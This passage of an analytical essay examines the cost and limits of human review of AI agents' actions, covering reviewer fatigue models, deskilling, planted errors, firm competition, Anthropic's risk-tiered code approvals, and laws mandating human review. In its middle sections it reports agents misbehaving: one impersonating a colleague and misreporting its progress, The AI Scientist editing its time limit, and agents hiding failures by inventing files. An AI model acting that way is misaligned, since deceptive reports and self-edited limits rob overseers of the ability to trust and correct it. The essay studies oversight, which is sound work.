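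In 23 cases, participants ran only general checks, such as asking the agent to review its own code. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that exposed the fault, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and didn't understand it.

Better programmers fixed more of the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A firm can probably raise its detection rate by hiring better programmers, but even the advanced ones left 43% of the faults in place.

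Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Finding a fault creates extra work, so this doesn't show that they would have fixed the other faults with five more minutes. In the second half of the experiment, after participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for some of the gain.

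A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence.

The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the faults, and little depended on the result. One participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The share of faults fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose.

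### A simulated reviewer who tires

*Looks Fine to Me* tested people on six tasks, whereas a working reviewer may face hundreds of prompts a day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models how such a reviewer might tire. The chance that the reviewer catches a bad action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has already checked and C is their capacity, the number they can check before they begin to tire. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every bad action up to that point. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20% after 65 reviews in total.

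Emre Turan, who wrote the paper, applied this model to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them difficult to classify. As the guard program described earlier sends more of these actions to the reviewer, the system at first becomes safer, because fewer dangerous actions go through unseen. Beyond some point it becomes less safe, because the reviewer is tired by the time some of the dangerous actions arrive.

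| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan simulated reviewers rather than studying real people. He assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and says that the rise and fall in safety follows from that assumption. The model also optimistically assumes that a fresh reviewer never misses anything.

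The fall in safety disappears if the firm divides the work among more reviewers. Five reviewers with a capacity of 25 could take 25 actions each and, in the model, catch every dangerous one. Together they would spend no more time on review than one person checking all 125, though the firm would need to find them other work for the rest of the day. Fatigue of this kind is a good reason not to give one person an endless queue, but it is weak evidence that people can't review everything.

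Some apparent misses may also be differences of opinion. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Human reviewers might agree more than this, or less, but a firm would have to decide what counts as a bad action before it could say how many its reviewers miss.

### How overseers lose their skill

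Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that, besides causing fatigue, overseeing an agent can over months weaken the abilities that overseeing requires. People who hand their work to an agent get less practice at it, but they still need the skill to judge what the agent did, especially in unusual cases, which are the hardest. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*.

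The best evidence of such a loss of skill probably comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find precancerous growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so some other change at the same time may explain the drop.

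Mitchell and colleagues rely more on developers' accounts of their own work and on an experiment that recorded the brain activity of people writing essays with a language model. That evidence is about using AI, so it doesn't show how much skill a full-time reviewer would lose. A reviewer who reads code all day might even get better at reading code while getting worse at writing it.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine gives the user a page to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise a step in a long plan already under way. This explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't improve at it. Participants in Dissanayake's experiment apparently improved within a single session, once they saw their results.

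Tired reviewers might also affect how agents behave. Suppose a developer counts each approval as a success and trains its agent to get more of them. A tired person approves a confident, easily skimmed summary more readily than a detailed one that mentions problems, so the training would favour confident summaries whether or not the work is good. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this but don't claim to have observed it.

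One proposed remedy is regular practice without AI. If reviewers spent one working day in ten doing the underlying job themselves, a 50-cent review would cost about 56 cents. That increase is modest if the practice preserves their skill, but the right amount of practice is unknown.

### What a larger budget buys back

Shorter shifts might reduce mistakes caused by tiredness, but the evidence is mixed. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a moving pointer for two hours and report when it made an unusually long jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. In 2016, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues published a British trial of breast screening that covered nearly 1.2 million women. Two people read each batch of mammograms, and in half of the batches they read in opposite orders so that they wouldn't both be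 tired when they reached the same images. But this didn't increase the number of cancers they found.

A firm can also plant errors among the real actions. Airport software similarly projects a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener afterwards. Becker and colleagues tested the idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 planted Ts to 250 ordinary pictures, with feedback after each planted one, made the students better at finding the real Ts, and false alarms remained rare.

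The students looked at a fifth more pictures to get that benefit. For agents, the extra work depends on how common the firm wants errors to seem. If real errors are very rare, raising the apparent error rate to P requires about P ÷ (1 − P) planted errors for each real action. A rate of 1% adds about 1% to the work, a rate of 10% adds 11%, and a rate of 50% doubles it.

Even at the 1% rate, a reviewer who checks 15,600 real actions a month would also see about 158 planted errors, enough for the firm to estimate that person's detection rate to within about eight percentage points. The firm could give a reviewer who does poorly a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues, who also recommend planted errors, warn that employers may use such records to judge staff for other purposes. The software must make sure that a planted action does nothing if the reviewer approves it.

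The main weakness of planted errors is that they have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people look for two different letters, the benefit of planting targets depended on how often each letter appeared among them. A firm can plant deleted files and leaked passwords, but it can't plant a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. Planted errors might therefore help reviewers find familiar faults without helping them find new ones.

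A second reader might do more than planted targets for the same effort. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested the two methods in the laboratory with simple images that imitated mammograms. Either two people searched each image, with a third to settle disagreements, or one person searched it along with many planted targets. In the more realistic experiment, planting targets led people to find more targets but also raise more false alarms. They had become readier to report a target but not clearly better at telling one from a harmless spot. In the other experiment, which used letters, people given planted targets also took longer to declare an image clear, about 23 seconds compared with 13.5 under double reading.

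If each reader catches 60% of bad actions and their misses are independent, two readers together catch 84%. The second reader costs as much as the first but adds only 24 percentage points, so each extra catch costs two and a half times as much. The gain is smaller if both tend to miss the same actions, and studies disagree about how often that happens. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which a target that one person missed was usually hard for the other as well. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) cites a letter-search study in which misses were largely random, which suggests that a second look would often succeed.

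As Manheim and Homewood pointed out, more review can't make up for missing knowledge. Two people who don't know how refunds should work will both pass the faulty code. In Dissanayake's hardest task, participants fixed 8% of the faults. Even if two such participants worked independently, at least one would fix a given fault only about 15% of the time.

Making people wait before they answer is less promising. Becker and colleagues list several methods that failed to fix people's tendency to miss rare targets, including a forced delay and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that larger rewards for finding particular targets helped people find rare ones, though rarity had a stronger effect than reward. A firm could therefore pay reviewers a bonus for each serious error they catch, as long as it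 doesn't also pay them for speed.

Showing reviewers better evidence may be the cheapest way to improve review. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some files. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who saw only those reports would have found nothing wrong, but one who saw a line showing that the agent had renamed its own account could have stopped it in seconds, without special expertise.

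Passi and Singh give a similar example from The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Anyone who saw the edit could have understood it.

### Work that an expert could check with enough time

Sometimes a reviewer can see everything and still need a long time to judge it. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years and said they were 99% certain it was correct, but they couldn't check all of it. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check every step.

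AI systems now produce mathematics much faster than that. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model wrote and OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a conventional program check each step by fixed rules. For these, a person has to check only that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. That still takes care. If a definition accidentally describes objects that can't exist, the program will accept any claim about them, because no counterexample can exist.

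OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of the manuscripts have no such proof and that two specialists need a month to check each one. The checking would take 50 years of specialists' time, so 50 people could do it in a year, though some narrow fields may have only a handful of people able to help. Little independent verification can have happened within days of publication, but a theorem can still be checked after it is published.

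Few agent actions could be proved correct in Lean, because a proof requires an exact statement of what counts as correct. Nobody has written such a statement for a fair reply to a complaint or a sensible choice of supplier. Ordinary software tests can check some of what can't be proved, but they can also mislead. One participant in Dissanayake's study assumed that code was correct because it had passed the tests.

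A larger budget helps with all this work, because the firm can pay for a specialist, more of the specialist's time, or a clearer specification that makes checking easier. The months of delay also matter, and a firm may reasonably decide that a result isn't worth the wait.

### Work that no person can judge unaided

In 2016 AlphaGo, the AI company DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game it made a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake but that turned out to be strong. If AlphaGo had needed a professional's approval for each move, the professional would probably have blocked that one, and hiring a better player would hardly have helped.

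A person reviewing a stronger Go player's moves can't distinguish an excellent move from a bad one that looks equally strange. Blocking both loses the benefit of having a better player, and approving both is rubber-stamping. More time might help a little, but some questions about a Go position are too complicated for any person to settle by thinking.

People can often test what they can't judge by looking. Nobody can read the billions of numbers in a newly trained AI model and say how it will behave, but a company can try the model on thousands of tasks before relying on it. A chemist who can't tell whether an unfamiliar molecule will work can make some and measure what it does. Tests like these make some reviews expensive that would otherwise be impossible. However, they cover only the situations that somebody thought to try, and they are of little use when the only real test of an action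 is to take it and nobody can undo it.

The agent's own explanation may help a reviewer, but it isn't independent evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that couldn't complete a task hid the failure, for example by inventing a file or replacing a source they couldn't reach. A reviewer who understands the work can check the explanation against the records, but one who doesn't has to take much of it on trust, or use another AI system to check it and then decide whether to trust that system.

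Human judgement can also improve. Go players have become stronger since 2016, partly by studying the moves of programs such as AlphaGo, and an action that baffles experts this year may be explained in textbooks five years from now. But if agents improve faster than people learn from them, the amount of work that no person can judge will keep growing.

### Which failures are limits

Much of users' approval fatigue comes from bad working conditions. One person answers hundreds of prompts while trying to finish another job, and often sees a summary instead of the action itself. Employers and software developers could change this without spending much. Planted errors, second readers, regular practice and months of specialists' time all cost money, and whether they are worth it depends on how much harm a missed bad action would do.

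Human reviewers probably cannot catch every bad action, however much money is spent on review. As agents make fewer mistakes, the remaining ones become harder for people to notice, although in total they may do less harm.

Human review is most firmly limited for actions that no living expert could judge before the agent takes them. A person who can't tell whether such an action is safe can still refuse it, but then loses whatever benefit it would have brought.

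## Why firms drop review they could afford

At the software company that He and colleagues followed, nearly a third of code changes went without human review by April 2026, although reviewing them would have taken each developer only a few hours a month. Those reviews may not have been worth even that much time. But a firm can also have a reason to drop review that is worth its cost, either because most of the harm it would prevent falls on other people or because a rival has stopped reviewing.

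### Harm to people outside the firm

The break-even rule counts all the harm that a bad action does, whoever suffers it. A firm that looks only at its own accounts counts just a share of that harm, s. It therefore drops review that is worth having when

s × p × d × H < c < p × d × H

As before, p is the chance that an action is bad, d the detection rate, H the harm and c the cost of a review.

Suppose an agent writes updates for software that clinics use to keep patients' records. A developer's fifteen-minute review costs $22.50 and catches 40% of the faulty updates. One update in 2,000 exposes records and causes $200,000 of harm. The software firm bears $30,000 of this in repairs and refunds, and the patients bear the rest. These figures are all assumed.

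Each review prevents $40 of expected harm but saves the firm only $6. The firm gains $16.50 per update by dropping review, while society as a whole, including the firm, loses $17.50. The firm would keep reviewing out of self-interest only if it bore more than 56% of the harm.

Even without competitors, a firm with the same costs would drop the review, and it would probably oppose a rule requiring it.

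### When a rival's choice matters

Now suppose two firms sell similar software and bear all the harm from bad updates themselves. The table gives each firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars, again with invented numbers.

| | Firm B reviews | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A reviews | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 5, B earns 10 |
| Firm A drops review | A earns 10, B earns 5 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

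Without review, a firm loses $2 million more to faulty updates than it saves on reviewers. But if only one firm drops review, it releases new features sooner and gains $4 million in business, while the firm that kept review loses $3 million.

If Firm B keeps review, Firm A earns 10 by dropping it and 8 by keeping it. If Firm B drops review, Firm A earns 6 by dropping it too and 5 by keeping it. Firm A therefore earns more without review whatever Firm B does, and the same is true of Firm B. Both therefore drop review and earn 6, although each would have earned 8 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

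These two firms, unlike the monopoly, would both gain from a rule that made them review.

They might also manage without one if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each firm reviews until it sees that the other has stopped, and then stops for good. A firm that drops review gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. Both firms will keep reviewing if they value next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. But review happens inside a company, where a rival can't easily see it. If the rival took four years to notice, both firms would have to value each year's profit at least 84% as much as the previous year's to keep reviewing. A start-up that may run out of money next year probably values future profit less than that.

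### The argument that competition removes people

Dan Hendrycks applies similar reasoning to a whole economy in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Firms differ in how much they hand over to AI, and they copy whatever works. If human involvement is slow or expensive, the firms that hand over more will grow and take business from the others, even if nobody intends to remove people from decisions.

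*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why dropping human review might be hard to reverse. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part in public life. If AI systems did more of this, people would have less power to demand anything, presumably including the return of human review.

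Neither argument is based on measurements of firms that dropped review. Both also hold only if human involvement puts a firm at a disadvantage, which isn't true everywhere. For example, a bank will lose customers if its unreviewed agents lose those customers' money.

The disadvantage may grow as agents improve, though. Osmani writes in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep up with programming because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, but that agents now write code faster than a senior engineer can read it. Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue more generally in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that the cost of automating a task keeps falling, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human time.

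By Amdahl's law, dropping review also saves a larger share of the total time as agents get faster. If a firm that dropped review while the other kept it therefore earned 14 instead of 10, the two firms would have to value next year's profit at least three-quarters as much as this year's to keep reviewing. But because people's time is scarce, checking is also more valuable to customers. Osmani calls checking the most leveraged place in software to be good at the moment, and a firm that can vouch for its agents' work may be able to charge more for it.

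### What might keep a firm reviewing

Liability is the most direct remedy for harm to outsiders, because it makes the firm pay for a larger share of the harm. If the software firm had to compensate the patients in full, each review would save it $40, so it would keep reviewing.

In practice, patients may never learn which company exposed their records, and a firm can't pay out more than it has. A start-up with $5 million that causes $100 million of harm can pay for at most 5% of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but he doesn't think liability alone is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him and agrees, arguing that the incentives are misaligned.

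Insurance could show a firm the cost of skipping review before anything goes wrong. If the firm were fully liable, an insurer would expect to pay out $100 for each unreviewed update and $60 for each reviewed one, so it could offer a discount of up to $40 for review that costs $22.50. But to set that discount, the insurer would need to know how many faults the reviewers catch and whether they read the updates before approving them. It would also need a record of past claims, which is hard to build for rare accidents with a new technology.

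Customers can insist on review too. Anthropic says most software teams want a person to approve every change, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. But customers also want speed. ITPro reports that half of developers don't check AI-generated code, because it takes longer than checking a colleague's. Customers' demands also might not protect the patients, who don't buy the software.

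Amodei believes competition for staff can also spread good practice. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this effect but suspects some candidates cite such practices because they think it will help them get hired.

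Accidents are expensive for the firm as well. OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. But the risk of a costly accident doesn't always deter a firm under pressure. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. Two crashes killed 346 people and cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Boeing surely wouldn't have chosen that outcome, so it probably underestimated the risk.

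In the two-firm example, these pressures would together have to cost a firm that drops review more than $2 million a year to make keeping it the better choice whatever the rival does.

### Code changes that no person has to approve

Anthropic has dropped human approval for some of its own code. In a post on 15 October 2026, summarised by the Japanese technology site @IT, it described how the Claude Code team reviews changes to Claude Code. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, and the team tries to minimise human review time without causing more incidents or reversing more changes.

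An AI classifier assigns each change to a risk level, which determines how many people must approve it.

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions that the team can switch off | None, if the automated checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive parts such as the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

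A second classifier can still flag a change for human review when its risk level doesn't require it. Automated tests and AI reviewers check every change, and any unresolved finding blocks it. Anthropic usually releases new features to its own staff first and then to the public in stages, which limits the harm from a missed fault.

Anthropic changed its position on approval within eight months. In March 2026 it introduced its AI code reviewer and wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that approving a change was "still a human call". In November it began selling Claude Ship, a set of agents that can approve routine changes under a policy the customer writes. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that, with the right settings, a change can go from proposal to finished code without human involvement. Help Net Security's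 *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that Anthropic advises most customers to let the approval agent only observe at first.

The number of changes grew at the same time, from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September across Anthropic's main shared codebase. The number of changes the Claude Code team accepted more than doubled from June to September, while the share it later reversed fell by more than 40%.

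That fall is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks. If the number of changes exactly doubled and the share reversed fell by exactly 40%, the team reversed a fifth more changes than before. The share could also have fallen because agents made more small, harmless changes, or because fewer people looked closely enough to find faults. The Tech Portal points out that the figures are Anthropic's own and nobody has independently checked them.

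@IT reports that Anthropic considers it extremely difficult, if not impossible, for people to review every line by hand at this pace. Anthropic could probably afford a quicker check. At fifteen minutes and $22.50 per change, reviewing 30,000 changes a day would cost $675,000, or about $20 million a month. That is under 0.4% of the monthly revenue implied by Reuters' August report. The work would take about 1,250 people reviewing for six hours a day, over a third of Anthropic's reported staff, so the company would have to hire many of them.

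### Rivalry, or review that had stopped paying

A firm with no rivals might choose the same three risk levels. Suppose one wording change in 500 contains a mistake that costs $200 to fix, and reviewers catch 40% of these mistakes. A $22.50 review then prevents 16 cents of expected harm. If mistakes in the automatic updater are just as common but cost $100,000 each, the same review prevents $80 of expected harm, well over its cost.

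Human review at Anthropic may also have been achieving little. Before Anthropic began using the AI reviewer, only 16% of its code changes received substantive comments, and afterwards 54% did. Some of the changes without comments may have had nothing wrong with them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automated check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's tests, but that result concerns users who approve an agent's commands, not engineers who review code. Even if the software catches more, a person might catch some of what it misses.

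Results from other companies are hard to interpret. ZURB's *intercom ai approved code ships five times faster with fewer reverts* says that at Intercom, a software company, AI-approved changes were reversed less often than human-approved ones. But ZURB recommends letting a risk score decide who reviews each change. If Intercom did this, people reviewed the riskier changes, which we would expect to be reversed more often even if people were the better reviewers.

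Judging by the price of AI review, speed seems to matter more to firms than reviewers' pay. Anthropic's AI reviewer costs customers $15 to $25 per review, about the same as fifteen minutes of a developer's time at the assumed rate. A firm that replaces the developer at that price saves little money, but it no longer has to wait for a person to be free. Shorter waits help any firm, especially one whose rivals release new features every few weeks.

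Competition may therefore have affected the number of changes more than the rules for approving them. A company under less pressure might have made 5,000 changes a day instead of 30,000 and had people review most of them.

The Claude Code team's measures may also leave out part of what it gave up. Code review used to spread knowledge of the code through a team, as well as find faults. @IT reports that nobody on the team now has a complete picture of Claude Code, and that members ask Claude when they need an explanation. The team doesn't see this as a problem. If it weakens people's ability to judge the riskier changes, the reversal rate might not show it for years.

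Anthropic could find out whether reviewing low-risk changes was still worth the cost by having experienced engineers check a random 1,000 of them, for $22,500. If the faults they found would have done less than $22,500 of harm, including harm to users, the company was right to drop the approvals. If the harm would have been much greater, the review was worth keeping, and Anthropic may have dropped it because of competition, because the harm fell on outsiders, or by mistake.

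Knowing when and why the company relaxed its rules would help show whether rivalry was the cause. Relaxing them after tests showed that the AI reviewers had improved would suggest that people's approval was no longer needed, while doing so after a competitor's release, with no new evidence about safety, would suggest rivalry. A statement that the company would restore the approvals as soon as its rivals did would also suggest rivalry, since review that isn't worth its cost doesn't become worthwhile because a rival does it.

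The team has no automatic way to tighten the approval rules when reversals or incidents increase, and its engineers want one before more changes go through without a person's approval. If Anthropic lets more through before building it, the company is probably putting speed ahead of its engineers' judgement.

For now, it looks as if the team dropped review of low-risk changes because it was no longer worth the effort. Changes to documentation and wording rarely do much harm, and the team kept human approval where mistakes could do more serious harm. But this conclusion depends on the classifier assigning dangerous changes to the right level.

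### What the labs say about slowing down

Leading AI companies have described being in a situation like the one in the two-firm table. They were talking about the pace of AI development, so this is indirect evidence about the review of agents' actions.

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable way to slow or pause frontier AI development worldwide. It said a pause by one lab would only change who leads, The Next Web reported. According to an analysis from Fudan University, a lab that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially without making the world safer. That lab corresponds to the firm that earns 5 in the table.

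Employees made a similar request. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a July statement in which roughly 1,337 people, including senior staff at the major Western labs, asked the US government to support international work on tools to pace automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown that would include his own company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed.

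Firms caught in a prisoner's dilemma would want a common rule, so these statements fit the second mechanism. They also fit less flattering explanations. A leading company might favour limits that make it harder for others to catch up, and endorsing a slowdown that may never happen commits the company to little. The executives also disagreed on how to slow down. Ghaffary reports that Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang expected companies to pace themselves, while Amodei wanted government regulation. According to the Israeli business daily Globes, Amodei also said his plan would not sacrifice commercial advantage or America's lead in AI.

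In November, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, ETV Bharat reports. A firm that wanted everyone to slow down but wouldn't do so alone would behave this way, but so would a firm that only claimed to want a slowdown.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show why an agreement between rivals would be hard to maintain. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drove the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but rivals can't keep to an agreement for long if they can't see what the others are doing. Outside evaluators like those Anthropic plans to admit could help by confirming that each company was keeping its promises, while keeping its methods confidential.

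Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. If Amodei is right, competition doesn't fully determine what a firm does, and a firm with money to spare can keep some review that its competitors have dropped.

Anthropic now plans to regularly publish figures that could provide better evidence than anyone's statements. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company calls this estimate conservative and computing power an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people. If the labs slowed down together, and both that share and the hours staff spend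 on review then rose, competition between them would be the most likely reason both had been low.

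## Whether human review could be required by law

A law requiring human review would bind all rival firms, so none of them could win business by dropping it. Several laws already require a person to take part in decisions that software makes or influences. These laws cover very few of the actions that agents take, and people have met some similar duties by signing documents they hadn't read.

### Laws that already require a person

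Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system, but nobody has to look at each output.

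The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. But the Act's recital 73, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. EU or national lawmakers who consider the double check disproportionate can also exempt police, border and asylum authorities, which are probably among the main users.

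Article 14 binds the provider of a system more than the company that uses it. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the provider has to specify oversight measures, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige the company to carry them out. The company must still assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk class, which covers only certain regulated products and eight listed areas of use. Even for high-risk agents, Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that a stop button is enough, since an agent that has taken an irreversible action may have no safe state to return to.

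These duties have not started yet. The National Law Review (2026) reports that a regulation in force since 27 July 2026 delayed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for high-risk systems built into products.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to avoid decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if a law allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to let companies use the contract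 exception even where a person could have made the decision.

A company might try to escape Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused someone a loan because of a low score, SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, regulators also expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule a decision, rather than just sign it, and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

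Colorado's legislature has changed the grounds on which a company can decline to provide human review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2024 act that would have let people appeal harmful automated decisions "via human review if technically feasible". The state never implemented that act, as the business magazine ColoradoBiz notes. Its replacement, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

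The old wording would have excused firms from human review almost only where it was impossible, while the new wording also excuses them where it costs too much. A court might even excuse a firm that drops worthwhile review because its rivals offer none, on the grounds that bearing a cost no competitor bears is commercially unreasonable. The attorney general must write rules on human review by January 2027 and could address this in them.

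Under the new act's definition of review, the reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence, and may not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind that output. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. Only the attorney general can enforce it. The privacy organisation EPIC complains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the industries likely to automate such decisions are exempt.

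California has had a stricter rule for health insurers since January 2025. Under the Physicians Make Decisions Act, AI may not deny, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another professional competent in the clinical issue must make that decision. A newer law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. The state's privacy rules encourage human review without requiring it. Businesses must let people opt out of certain automated decisions unless they offer an appeal to a human reviewer, according to DLA Piper (2026).

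On 30 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), the act bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use any output that this person can't corroborate. The act doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer could claim that the system's score was only one of several factors.

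The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives an example in which AI reads timecards and reports that an employee is often absent. A reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that the absences were protected leave, so the employer can't act on the report. California's act lets reviewers rely on the data that the system used as well as on their own evidence, although TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) suggests that they must bring their own. A reviewer who looked only at the timecards might have confirmed the mistake.

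Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that also covered hiring, promotions and most other employment decisions, which the 2026 act leaves out (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). He objected that the bill required unfocused notices from businesses that used even the most innocuous tools (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* reports that business groups complained about the cost to small firms of treating contractors as employees. In these reports, neither Newsom nor the business groups objected that a person can't check a dismissal.

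Checking dismissals is easy to require because there are so few of them. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people a month. Suppose 170,000 of these are in California and AI plays the main part in all of them. Corroborating them at half an hour each would take about 650 full-time reviewers. Reviewing every decision that Anthropic's agents made in August, at thirty seconds each, would take about 64,000 reviewers. An agent that edits code or orders supplies can take millions of actions that none of these laws requires anyone to review.

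### Reviews that became signatures

In many American states, a lender that wants to seize a home must go to court with a sworn statement about the debt. The signer swears to know the facts. In 2010, the public learned that employees of large lenders had been signing thousands of these statements. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month without personally checking the records behind them. Even if he did nothing else for 160 hours a month, he had about 58 seconds for each.

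The courts had accepted such statements until borrowers' lawyers questioned the signers under oath. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement, which also covered other abuses. A proper check would have been affordable. If it took half an hour and the employee cost $40 an hour, it would have added $20 to each case.

Insurers' doctors have handled some refusals of payment in much the same way. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said he could submit fifty refusals in ten seconds.

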